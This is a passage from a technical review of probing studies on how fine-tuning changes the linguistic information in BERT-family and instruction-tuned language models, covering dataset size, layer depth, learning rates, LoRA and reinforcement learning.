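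### Properties of whole sentences

Edge probes and structural probes use the vectors of individual words, but Mosbach and Khokhlova tested what a linear probe could recover from one vector for the whole sentence. They compared BERT with two variants of it. RoBERTa was trained for longer on more text and without a sentence-level task, and ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer.

Each of the three probes was trained to detect a different change to a sentence: two neighbouring words swapped, a noun or verb replaced at random, or two joined clauses swapped. The fine-tuning tasks were CoLA, SST-2, SQuAD and RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), which has only about 2,500 training examples. The table gives the change in accuracy on swapped words, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12. "CLS" and "Average" are the two ways of representing the sentence.

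| Fine-tuning task | BERT, CLS | BERT, Average | RoBERTa, CLS | RoBERTa, Average | ALBERT, CLS | ALBERT, Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +4.73 | +1.45 | +5.35 | +1.74 | +3.39 | +0.66 |
| SST-2 | −4.63 | −3.24 | −7.22 | −4.87 | −5.15 | −2.73 |
| RTE | −0.39 | −0.31 | +0.44 | −1.32 | −0.43 | −0.82 |
| SQuAD | −1.50 | −1.66 | −4.33 | −3.09 | −3.46 | −3.11 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA, a grammar task, raised probe accuracy in all three models, and fine-tuning on SST-2, a sentiment task, lowered it, as one might expect. RoBERTa lost a substantial 7.22 points after SST-2. Guessing gives 50% on this test, so the pretrained model scored at most 50 points above chance, and fine-tuning removed at least 14% of its margin over chance. With averaged vectors, the loss was 4.87 points, or at least 9.7% of the margin.

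The gains from fine-tuning on CoLA shrink much more when the probe uses the average of the token vectors instead of the CLS vector. RoBERTa's gain falls from 5.35 points to 1.74. The improved CLS vectors are also seldom much better than the average of the pretrained model's token vectors. So the model probably had most of this information about word order before fine-tuning, spread over its token vectors, and fine-tuning gathered it into the CLS vector.

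Mosbach and Khokhlova tested this explanation by looking at attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from the others. Each attention head gives every token *i* in the sentence a weight *a*ᵢ, and the entropy of these weights,

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢ log *a*ᵢ

is highest when the head spreads its attention evenly. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA in the usual way, the entropy for the CLS token rose sharply in the last three layers, so CLS was drawing on more of the sentence. When they fine-tuned with the average as the input to the output layer, the entropy changed little. This supports the explanation, although it does not show that the change in attention caused the whole gain.

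Averaging does not always make the changes smaller. After fine-tuning on SST-2, RoBERTa's accuracy on swapped clauses fell by only 0.63 points with the CLS vector but by 3.83 with the average. Mosbach and Khokhlova found that RoBERTa's CLS vector did poorly on this test even before fine-tuning, which they attribute to the lack of a sentence-level task in pretraining. A low starting score leaves less room to fall, so the small drop is weak evidence that the information survived.

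Miaschi and colleagues also probed the CLS vector, but for 68 numerical features of a sentence, such as its length, the depth of its syntax tree and the proportion of its words that are verbs. They fine-tuned ten versions of BERT to identify a writer's native language from a sentence of an English essay. Each version distinguished Italian speakers from speakers of one other language. A linear probe then predicted the 68 features for sentences from an independent collection, and its score was the rank correlation ρ between the predicted and true values.

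Average scores fell in all ten models, especially in the higher layers. They fell most in the model that separated Spanish from Italian speakers, and much less in models that separated Italian speakers from speakers of unrelated languages, such as Korean. The table gives three of the drops at the output layer, in hundredths of ρ.

| Feature | Korean–Italian | Spanish–Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 7.5 | 20 |
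| Proportion of punctuation | 6.2 | 21 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The model with the larger losses was also less accurate, getting 70% of sentences right, compared with 86% for Korean. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that telling apart speakers of similar languages requires more task-specific information, which displaces general information about language. The ten comparisons fit this account but don't test it directly. The paper doesn't mark most of the individual drops as statistically significant, including the drop of 20 for variety of vocabulary.

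These scores are hard to interpret because many of the features depend on sentence length. For features of tree structure, length alone gave an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for pretrained BERT averaged over its layers, so context added only about 8 hundredths. A drop of 5.6 hundredths could mean that fine-tuning removed much of that gain, or the fine-tuned vectors could just encode sentence length less well.

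### How far the representations move

Probes can detect only properties that researchers have labeled. To measure other changes, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each fine-tuned model with pretrained BERT. On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning on MNLI changed the representations least, and even at the second-to-last layer the similarity was 0.84. The SQuAD model stayed close to pretrained BERT through layer 7, then diverged quickly. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5, about where its structural-probe scores began to improve.

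Merchant and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how much of BERT each task needed. In the first, they froze BERT from the bottom up and fine-tuned only the remaining layers. Accuracy on MNLI held up unless they also froze the last two layers, while performance on SQuAD dropped significantly when they fine-tuned three or fewer layers. In the second, they removed the top layers. Three layers were enough to score about as well as the full model on MNLI, and five were enough on SQuAD. Parsing performance fell more in both experiments. Good performance on MNLI and SQuAD therefore does not require deep changes to BERT, which helps explain why probes could still recover so much of what the pretrained model encoded.

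Mosbach and Khokhlova used a different measure of the change, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts words. They took the output layer that BERT and RoBERTa had used to predict hidden words in pretraining and attached it to the fine-tuned models. Perplexity rose after fine-tuning on both CoLA and SST-2, and more after SST-2. Most of the increase disappeared when they replaced the top fine-tuned layers with the pretrained ones.

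This result does not show that the model lost knowledge. The old output layer works like a transferred probe, so it would also fail if fine-tuning had merely rotated the vectors. Fine-tuning on CoLA raised perplexity but made word order easier for refitted probes to detect. Mosbach and Khokhlova conclude that perplexity shows large changes in the representations but not whether those changes are good or bad for linguistic information.

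Merchant and colleagues also tested whether the changes extended beyond the task data. They measured how far representations drifted from those of pretrained BERT on unseen examples from MNLI and SQuAD and on random Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining text. In both models, the representations of the Wikipedia sentences drifted much less.

The fine-tuned models' similarity to the pretrained model on Wikipedia sentences does not show that they perform well on out-of-distribution data, because those sentences had no task labels against which to measure accuracy. Low drift could even be a bad sign. The output layer learns to classify the altered vectors that fine-tuning produces for the task data. If the vectors for unfamiliar inputs stay close to their pretrained values, the output layer may receive vectors unlike those it was trained on. Merchant and colleagues interpret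 the result as showing room for improvement in generalization.

The Wikipedia sentences also differ from the data on which fine-tuned models usually fail. HANS, for example, has sentence pairs in the same format as MNLI, so fine-tuning might change their representations as much as it changes those of MNLI pairs. The contrast is also unusual for SQuAD, because its passages come from Wikipedia. Merchant and colleagues found similar trends when they used only the questions, so the presence of a passage does not explain the difference. But the Wikipedia sentences still differ from SQuAD inputs because they are not questions that the model has to answer.

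### Why the conclusions differ

Merendi, Dell'Orletta and Venturi wrote in *On the Nature of BERT* (2022) that researchers agreed that the upper layers change most but disagreed on whether fine-tuning preserves, reinforces or erases linguistic information. One reason for the disagreement is that studies probe different vectors. Miaschi and colleagues found the largest losses in the last layer's CLS vector, which a classification task trains most directly. Merchant and colleagues' edge probes used the vectors of the labelled words. The MNLI model's output layer takes only the CLS vector as input, so the task trains the other vectors in the last layer less directly. The SQuAD output layer uses every token's vector, which may be why SQuAD lowered the scores for part of speech, dependencies and semantic roles more than MNLI did.

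The type of probe may also affect the measured loss. An edge probe's small network can recover some information that a linear probe misses. If fine-tuning made a property harder to separate with a weighted sum, the linear probes used by Mosbach and Khokhlova and by Miaschi and colleagues would show a larger loss than an edge probe, even on the same vectors. None of these studies applied both kinds of probe to the same property, so the size of this effect is unknown.

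The scores also can't be compared directly, because five points of F1, five points of accuracy on a yes-or-no test and 0.05 of a rank correlation are different amounts of change. Even for one probe and one model, the share of syntactic links recovered can fall while the rank correlation hardly changes, so a researcher can describe syntax as damaged or preserved depending on which score they give more weight.

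SQuAD allows the best comparison because three of the research groups used it, and all three found a modest loss. Merchant and colleagues measured drops of up to 2.90 F1 points, Mosbach and Khokhlova measured drops of 1.50 to 4.33 points on swapped words in the upper layers, and Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found a gradual fall in recovered links. The studies that disagree most used different tasks, and their disagreement partly reflects whether researchers compare a drop with zero or with the much lower score of an untrained network.

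These figures describe ordinary fine-tuning, which lasts a few epochs for most tasks. Losses can be far greater after long training. Merendi and colleagues trained an Italian BERT for 50 epochs, and the last layer's score for simple features such as sentence length fell from 0.8 to 0.1. Waldis and colleagues also measured large drops after fine-tuning on stance detection.

### Generative models before and after instruction tuning

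No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the broad edge-probing comparison on a large generative model before and after fine-tuning on a single task. The closest recent evidence comes from comparisons between base models, which have only been pretrained, and their instruction-tuned versions, which have been further trained to follow requests. These comparisons are less controlled than those with BERT because developers choose the training data and may combine several kinds of training. Researchers therefore cannot attribute a change to one task.

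In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), Linyang He and colleagues probed base and chat models with minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single respect. Instruction tuning did not significantly change the probe scores, but it improved the models' answers to direct questions about linguistic form. This resembles the picture of BERT in which fine-tuning changes linguistic information little, except that here performance improved on questions about language itself.

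In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) found larger changes on a harder distinction. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. Lu et al. trained linear probes to identify the right person in 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. The table gives the best probe accuracy at any layer, in per cent. Guessing would give 50%.

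| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 93.8 | 83.3 | −10.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.6 | 95.8 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.2 | 62.5 | −18.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.8 | 75.0 | −20.8 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 60.4 | 66.7 | +6.3 |

The drops in the two Llama models are much larger than most of those in BERT. But the scores are based on 48 sentences, so a single sentence changes a score by about two points. Taking the best result over many layers and several combinations of vectors also makes it more likely that a high score is due to chance. When Lu and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, the drop in Qwen3-0.6B shrank from 10.5 points to 7.7.

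It is also unclear what the probes had learned, because a probe can solve the task by memorizing that "promise" points to the first person and "tell" to the second. To test for this, Lu and colleagues held out every sentence with a given main verb and trained the probe on the rest. On sentences of the "promise" type, accuracy fell substantially in the six smaller models they tested, including both versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. It held up only in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, for which they did not probe a base version. The losses in the small models may therefore mean that the verb's identity became harder to read, not that the models lost the grammatical relation.

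Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can change how models use this information, but not whether they encode it. Their results for Llama fit that conclusion poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell by 6.3 points while the probe's accuracy fell by 18.7. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe's accuracy fell but the answers stayed as accurate as before. These results do not necessarily contradict those of He and colleagues, whose significance test over many minimal pairs could miss a loss confined to one construction.

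*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces the parts of a model that handle subject-verb agreement and compares them across languages. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning did not consistently change how similar these parts were between languages. This suggests that the mechanism is stable, but similarity between languages does not measure how much linguistic information a probe can recover.

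*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes on six base models and excludes instruction-tuned ones, on the grounds that instruction tuning alters next-word probabilities in ways that would confound the analysis. This is sensible for a study of pretraining, but such exclusions are one reason before-and-after evidence on current models remains scarce.

In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B to predict the next word in text where they had replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives with related words. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on seven classification tasks. The models that improved most on those tasks were not necessarily the ones whose representations had changed most, as measured by linear probes and CKA.

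## What determines the size of the loss and the layers where it occurs?

The number of weight updates during fine-tuning strongly affects probe scores, but studies that compare tasks often don't control for it. The task, the pretrained model and the probed property also matter. Losses are usually largest in the upper layers, but in some models they begin in the middle layers. More recent work covers learning rates, low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning, but it mostly measures representational drift rather than losses in probe scores.

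### Dataset size and the number of updates

In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022), Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on CoLA, SST-2, QQP, MNLI and MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus), which has only 3,600 examples. They trained for five epochs, kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, and refitted linear probes. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples per task.

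A probe on the last layer of pretrained BERT scored 83.23% on the test for swapped neighbouring words, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows how many percentage points this score rose or fell after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning task | Full dataset | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MNLI | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |
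| SST-2 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| MRPC | −3.87 | | −3.45 | −2.31 |
| CoLA | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |

Fine-tuning on all of QQP lowered the probe's score to 54.11%, which removed 88% of its margin over guessing. Fine-tuning on 7,000 QQP examples removed only 17%. With 1,000 examples, fine-tuning on any task except CoLA lowered the score by 2 or 3 points. The differences between these tasks' losses are hard to distinguish from noise, because scores varied by about 1 point when Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated some of their experiments.

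A probe for randomly replaced words showed a similar pattern, losing 10.45 points after training on the full QQP dataset and 0.65 after training on 7,000 examples. Two other probes, for swapped clauses and for whether the direct object is singular or plural, showed no clear pattern, so the effect of dataset size depends on the property being probed.

A larger dataset has more varied examples, but at a fixed number of epochs it also leads to more weight updates. To separate the two effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of QQP or MNLI for one epoch, then gave models trained on the small subsets the same number of updates, which took more than 50 passes through the same 7,000 examples. The table shows the changes in word-order accuracy at the last layer, calculated from their scores.

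| Training | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 examples, five epochs | −5.70 | −8.84 |
| 7,000 examples, as many updates as one full epoch | −10.08 | −15.93 |
| Full dataset, one epoch | −9.98 | −17.41 |
| Full dataset, five epochs | −29.12 | −19.52 |

Training for more updates on the same 7,000 examples nearly doubled the loss on both tasks. The full dataset and the subset gave almost the same result when the number of updates was equal. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the number of updates matters more than the variety of examples.

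For QQP, however, the gap between the full dataset and the subset closed mainly because the full-data model now trained for one epoch instead of five. The experiment doesn't show whether 7,000 examples would also produce a 29-point loss if training continued for as long. Most of the MNLI loss occurred in the first epoch, whereas about two-thirds of the QQP loss came later.

### Why tasks of unequal size are hard to compare

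MNLI has 46 times as many examples as CoLA, so a model fine-tuned on MNLI gets 46 times as many updates if the number of epochs and the batch size are the same. If probing accuracy then changes more for one model than for the other, the cause could be what the tasks require or just the length of training. For example, Mosbach and Khokhlova found almost no change in word-order accuracy after fine-tuning on RTE. RTE is a very small dataset, so the cause may be the small number of updates rather than the textual entailment task.

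Mehrafarin and colleagues argue that comparisons between fine-tuned models are valid only if the fine-tuning datasets are similar in size. They also suggest that models trained on equal amounts of data encode nearly the same linguistic knowledge, whatever the task. Their word-order results do not support this second claim. Fine-tuning on 7,000 CoLA examples raised probing accuracy by 6.09 points, while fine-tuning on 7,000 MNLI examples lowered it by 8.84.

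Matching the number of updates does not remove the differences between tasks either. Five epochs on SST-2 cover about 335,000 training examples, counting repeats, which is close to one epoch on QQP or MNLI. The losses were 5.77 points for SST-2, 9.98 for QQP and 17.41 for MNLI. The comparison is approximate because the best SST-2 checkpoint may have come before the fifth epoch, but it suggests that additional updates cause larger losses on some tasks than on others.

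Using less data also makes the model worse at the task. BERT's MNLI accuracy was 83.2% after training on the full dataset and 73.7% after 7,000 examples. A smaller drop in probe scores may therefore partly reflect that the model learned less of the task. Researchers could address both problems by plotting probe scores and task accuracy against the number of updates.

### Reversing the effect with a second task

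Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on a second task could reverse the changes from the first. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, then CoLA, then SST-2 again, and repeated the experiment starting with CoLA. After each stage, the probe scores were close to those of a model fine-tuned only on the most recent task. CoLA could therefore restore the word-order accuracy that SST-2 had lowered, and SST-2 could undo the gain from CoLA.

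MRPC and QQP, which is about a hundred times larger, did not reverse each other in this way. Whichever dataset came first, probe scores ended near the low level that QQP produced alone. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that dataset size limits how much of the earlier information a later task can recover.

MRPC may also have failed to restore word order because the task requires little information about it. Fine-tuning on MRPC alone lowered word-order accuracy by 3.87 points, whereas CoLA raised it. Training on CoLA after QQP would help separate the effects of dataset size and task, but the experiments did not include that sequence. They also don't show whether a loss that later training reverses was a real loss of information.

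### Which layers lose the most

In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments, the changes grew with depth. The table gives the changes in word-order accuracy after fine-tuning on the full datasets.

| Layer | Pretrained score | After QQP | After MNLI | After SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.60 | +1.93 | −2.01 | −0.74 |
| 7 | 75.93 | −12.63 | −7.94 | −2.26 |
| 11 | 82.39 | −26.97 | −17.31 | −3.81 |
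| 12 | 83.23 | −29.12 | −19.52 | −5.77 |

The pretrained score at layer 2 was already close to guessing, so it could not fall far. But the upper layers also lost a larger share of their margin over guessing. Fine-tuning on QQP removed about 49% of that margin at layer 7 and 88% at layer 12.

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) found in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* that this pattern depends strongly on the model. They compared BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a model of similar size trained to predict words one at a time in varying orders. They fine-tuned each model on six tasks with identical settings and ran each experiment three times. The tasks were SST-2, MNLI, RTE, MRPC, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and STS-B (rating how similar two sentences are in meaning).

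Durrani and colleagues then refitted linear probes on each layer to predict a word's part of speech, the type of short phrase it belongs to (chunking), and its kind of meaning (semantic tagging). In BERT, probe accuracy stayed stable through layer 9 for every fine-tuning task except MNLI, where it began to fall between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began to fall as early as layer 5. Accuracy in the upper layers fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

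To see where the information remained, Durrani and colleagues ranked individual neurons, meaning single numbers in the layers' vectors, by their weights in a probe trained on all of them at once. Each model has 9,984 neurons, including those in the initial word vectors. After RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST-2 and XLNet on QNLI, more of the top-ranked neurons for chunking were in lower layers and fewer in upper ones. BERT showed no such shift.

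They also trained probes on only the top or bottom 5% of the ranking. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for the bottom 5%.

| Fine-tuning task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 95.3 | 91.2 |
| MRPC | 94.6 | 91.9 | 78.8 |
| RTE | 94.8 | 90.4 | 87.9 |
| STS-B | 94.6 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| MNLI | 93.9 | 84.8 | 41.1 |
| SST-2 | 94.2 | 60.4 | 35.2 |
| QNLI | 94.6 | 84.3 | 10.3 |

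For the top 5%, accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points in any model. So even XLNet as a whole still encoded part of speech after fine-tuning, though in far fewer neurons. Probing only its last layer would have shown a drastic loss.

Durrani and colleagues' layer results suggest that the upper layers lose linguistic information during fine-tuning while the lower layers keep most of theirs. This is simpler than their own account, in which the information moves to the lower layers. In RoBERTa and XLNet, fine-tuning did not raise the probe's score above the pretrained baseline at any layer, so there is no sign that the lower layers gained information. If neurons in the upper layers became less informative, more of the top-ranked neurons would be in the lower layers even without a gain there.

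After fine-tuning on STS-B, RTE and MRPC, the upper layers preserved core linguistic information, and Durrani and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend on it more. But these are also the three smallest datasets, so their size may explain the result instead, a problem that Mehrafarin and colleagues later identified. The comparison between models is more convincing because all three had the same data and settings. Durrani and colleagues conjecture that BERT kept more information in its upper layers because it encodes linguistic properties more redundantly.

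Durrani and colleagues also removed either the top or the bottom six layers and measured accuracy on the tasks. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 86.4% with all its layers, 84.4% without the top six and 61.6% without the bottom six. BERT scored 84.0%, 81.2% and 78.4%, respectively. They attribute RoBERTa's larger drop to the concentration of linguistic information in its lower layers, but removing those layers also removes everything else they compute. On QNLI, removing the bottom six layers lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for both XLNet and BERT, even though fine-tuning had affected linguistic information in the two models very differently.

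### Why the upper layers usually change most

The architecture explains part of the pattern. Each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input, so changes can accumulate with depth. Layer 12's representations reflect changes to the weights of all 12 layers, while layer 2's reflect only changes to the first two layers and the initial word vectors.

The top layers are also closest to the output, where the training error is computed. When BERT is fine-tuned for classification, its top layers have to help choose between a few labels instead of predicting hidden words, so information about individual words may no longer be useful there.

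Reward models learn to score answers according to preferences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) attributes the drift in their representations to how close the layers are to the output. When researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model, its representations changed most in the middle and final layers.

The measured change also depends on the input. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that base models and their instruction-tuned versions had similar activations at all depths on web text, but that the later layers were much less similar on prompts that tested instruction following. The paper suggests that early layers handle basic grammar, which a model needs with or without instruction tuning. It also notes that developers might have trained only the later layers.

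Losses usually occur near the output, but there are clear exceptions. Fine-tuning on QQP lowered word-order accuracy by 12.63 points at layer 7 of BERT, and losses in RoBERTa and XLNet began at layer 5. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning on parsing changed BERT from layer 4 or 5 upward. Lu and colleagues found that in Qwen3 models, including instruction-tuned ones, probes of the final layers could still identify who should "leave" in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave".

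Upper layers can also change a lot without any probing loss. After Iyer and Shani continued training Llama-3-8B on next-word prediction, the final layer's CKA similarity to the original model was about 0.8. Yet part-of-speech accuracy rose by about 1.5 points at that layer and barely changed in the lowest layers. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in models trained only on the original sentences, so the word replacements do not explain most of the gain. Part-of-speech information was still useful in the upper layers because the model was still being trained to predict words. This suggests that layers near the output are likely to drift, while the training objective helps determine whether probing accuracy rises or falls.

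### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, so two runs with the same number of updates can change a model by very different amounts. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations at several learning rates. To measure drift, they found the *k* directions along which each model's activations varied most and compared them before and after fine-tuning:

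MPA = (1/*k*) Σ arccos σᵢ(*Q*₀*Q*₁ᵀ)

Here *Q*₀ and *Q*₁ contain the directions for the base and fine-tuned models, and σᵢ, the *i*-th singular value of their product, is the cosine of an angle between the two sets. The mean principal angle (MPA) is the average of these angles and is zero if both sets span the same space.

At any given training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had larger angles. Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single updates. As they increased the size of an update, the angle grew roughly in proportion, but the training loss fell by less and less. Larger updates therefore cause more drift for the same improvement on the training data.

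Drift also depends on which pretrained checkpoint is fine-tuned. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, drift after fine-tuning was about the same for checkpoints from most of pretraining, then rose sharply for those from the final phase, when developers lowered the pretraining learning rate. Rofin and colleagues attribute the rise to greater sharpness, meaning that small changes to the weights alter the model's predictions more. In a more direct test of whether lowering the learning rate increases sharpness, they continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps with and without lowering the rate, but sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the test was too short or that the different training data affected the result.

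These angles measure drift rather than probing loss, but they show that the number of updates alone does not describe the amount of training. Mehrafarin and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their experiments cannot show whether smaller updates would have reduced the losses.

Drift can also occur early. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of a model for images and text, found that the ranking of runs by CKA was almost the same after one epoch as after six. The learning rate was near its peak in the first epoch, when the median run completed 40% of its total weight change. But probing losses can occur later, as they did on QQP.

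### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits the changes that training can make to *W*. A low rank might therefore be expected to preserve more linguistic information, but recent studies provide only indirect evidence.

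*Which LoRA?* (2026) compared several versions of LoRA for instruction tuning in multiple languages and found no noticeable change in the layers' language representations. However, the reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* also used LoRA, and the representations in their middle and final layers drifted. LoRA can change representations even though it freezes the original weights, because the matrices it adds affect every later layer.

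*SliceFine* (2025) tested a related method that trains only a small slice of the pretrained weights. Higher ranks produced more drift on SST-2 and CoLA, especially in the upper layers, but on MRPC and QQP the final layer stayed close to the pretrained model even at higher ranks. The QQP result contrasts with the 29-point loss in BERT after full fine-tuning, but CKA could have missed a loss of word-order information. None of these three studies uses refitted linguistic probes to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they do not show which method causes the larger probing loss.

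### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from a dataset, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers that it generates itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two and found that reinforcement learning changed a model's output probabilities much less for the same performance on the new task. Representations also drifted during training, and the methods differed in how this drift related to the loss of earlier abilities.

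Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller change in outputs under reinforcement learning to the source of the training answers. The model generates these answers itself, so it already gives them some probability, and training only has to make the good ones more likely. Training on answers from elsewhere can move the model much further from its starting point. In their experiments, methods that used the model's own answers changed its output probabilities less, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers. These comparisons measured outputs, so they do not show that reinforcement learning also causes less representational drift.

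*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features, patterns of activation that a separate network extracted from the model. Over 13 checkpoints of training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting and the structure of written reasoning, which again suggests that the upper layers adapt to the form of the output.

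Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, came closer to a probing comparison. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, then measured how well the models' representations separated examples with and without a behaviour, such as refusing a request. They calculated the distance between the two groups' average representations after training and divided it by the distance before. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while GRPO largely preserved it. Supervised fine-tuning was less disruptive with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. In one model, raising the penalty increased the ratio for refusal from 0.87 to 0.92.

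If the spread within each group shrinks by the same proportion as the distance between them, a refitted linear probe can separate the groups as well as before, so a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a lower probe score. Elcock and colleagues studied behaviours rather than grammar, and some of their concepts barely changed under either method. Their results therefore cannot show whether reinforcement learning preserves syntax better than supervised fine-tuning.

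## When a probe's score falls, is the information gone or harder to read?

A probe's score can fall even when the information is still in the model. Fine-tuning may have destroyed the information, but it may also have encoded it in a form that a linear probe misses, or moved it to a layer, token or direction that the probe does not read. Fine-tuning may also leave the information intact but stop the model's output from depending on it. A refitted probe's score then stays the same while the model's behaviour gets worse, which is easy to mistake for forgetting. Telling these cases apart takes more than one kind of test.

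### Four cases and their tests

Moves between layers or tokens call for a different test from changes of direction, so the table lists them separately.

| What happened to the information | Test | Result that points to this case |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning destroyed it | Strong probes at every layer and token, then retraining | Every probe fails, and relearning takes as long as learning from scratch |
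| It is present but no longer linearly readable | Nonlinear probe | The linear probe's score falls and the nonlinear probe's does not |
| It moved to another layer or token | Probes at all layers and tokens | The score falls in one place but stays high in another |
| It moved to another direction | Refitted and transferred probes | Only the transferred probe fails |
| It is intact but disconnected from the output | Refitted probe and brief retraining | The probe still succeeds, and the lost behaviour returns quickly |

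Loss of information is the hardest case to establish, because a better probe might succeed where every earlier one failed. Complete loss is also rare, at least in generative models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in models that read from left to right, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. They also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. A vector that identifies the prompt also determines, in principle, all of the prompt's grammatical properties.

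But a model can keep the text without keeping a linguistic analysis of it. A probe that had to reconstruct the sentence and then parse it would be producing the analysis itself. This is why probes score much lower on an untrained BERT than on the pretrained one. In practice, "destroyed" means the model no longer computes the property in a form that a reasonably simple probe can extract. The proof also doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, and it can fail for models whose weights have been rounded to low precision.

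Nonlinear probes can find a lot that linear ones miss. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) compared a linear probe with one that can also multiply two weighted sums of a vector's numbers. The second probe's AUC was 16.8 to 20.0 points higher on what they call a cross-token agreement task, across several sizes of the generative model Pythia. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.) Applying this to fine-tuning would require running both probes on the model before and after fine-tuning, with control tasks to check that the larger probe is not just memorizing. Mosbach and Khokhlova left open whether the drops in their probe scores reflected lost information or poorer linear separability.

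Mehrafarin and colleagues measured a large drop in a probe's word-order score after fine-tuning BERT on QQP, but the usual methods can't settle whether the information was lost. They refitted the probe after fine-tuning, so a rotation of the vectors can't explain the drop. A move to a lower layer explains little of it, since the best score at layers 2, 7, 11 and 12 was 63.30%, compared with 83.23% before fine-tuning. The information could still be there in a nonlinear form, or in vectors that the probe did not read.

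Retraining can help to decide such cases, but the retrained model needs to be compared with one that has to learn the property from scratch. For example, when fine-tuning on CoLA restored the word-order accuracy that fine-tuning on SST-2 had lowered, it might have taught the model the information again.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents each word as a vector of two numbers, (*x*, *y*), and a linear probe labels the word a noun if *x* is positive and a verb if *x* is negative. Fine-tuning then rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*).

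| Word | Before | After | Transferred probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | Verb | Noun |
| Noun 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | Noun | Noun |
| Verb 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | Verb | Verb |
| Verb 2 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | Noun | Verb |

The transferred probe still uses the first number and classifies two of the four words correctly, which is no better than guessing. The refitted probe learns to use the second number and classifies all four correctly.

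If fine-tuning instead set the first number in each vector to zero, each noun would have the same vector as one of the verbs, and no probe could tell the two apart. If it moved the nouns to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the verbs to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line could separate the nouns from the verbs, so a linear probe would get at most three of the four words right. A probe that multiplied the two numbers would still get all four right, because the product is positive for nouns and negative for verbs.

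After a rotation of 30 degrees, the transferred probe would still label all four words correctly. It would start to mislabel words only at about 63 degrees, because the nouns and verbs are far apart compared with the spread within each group.

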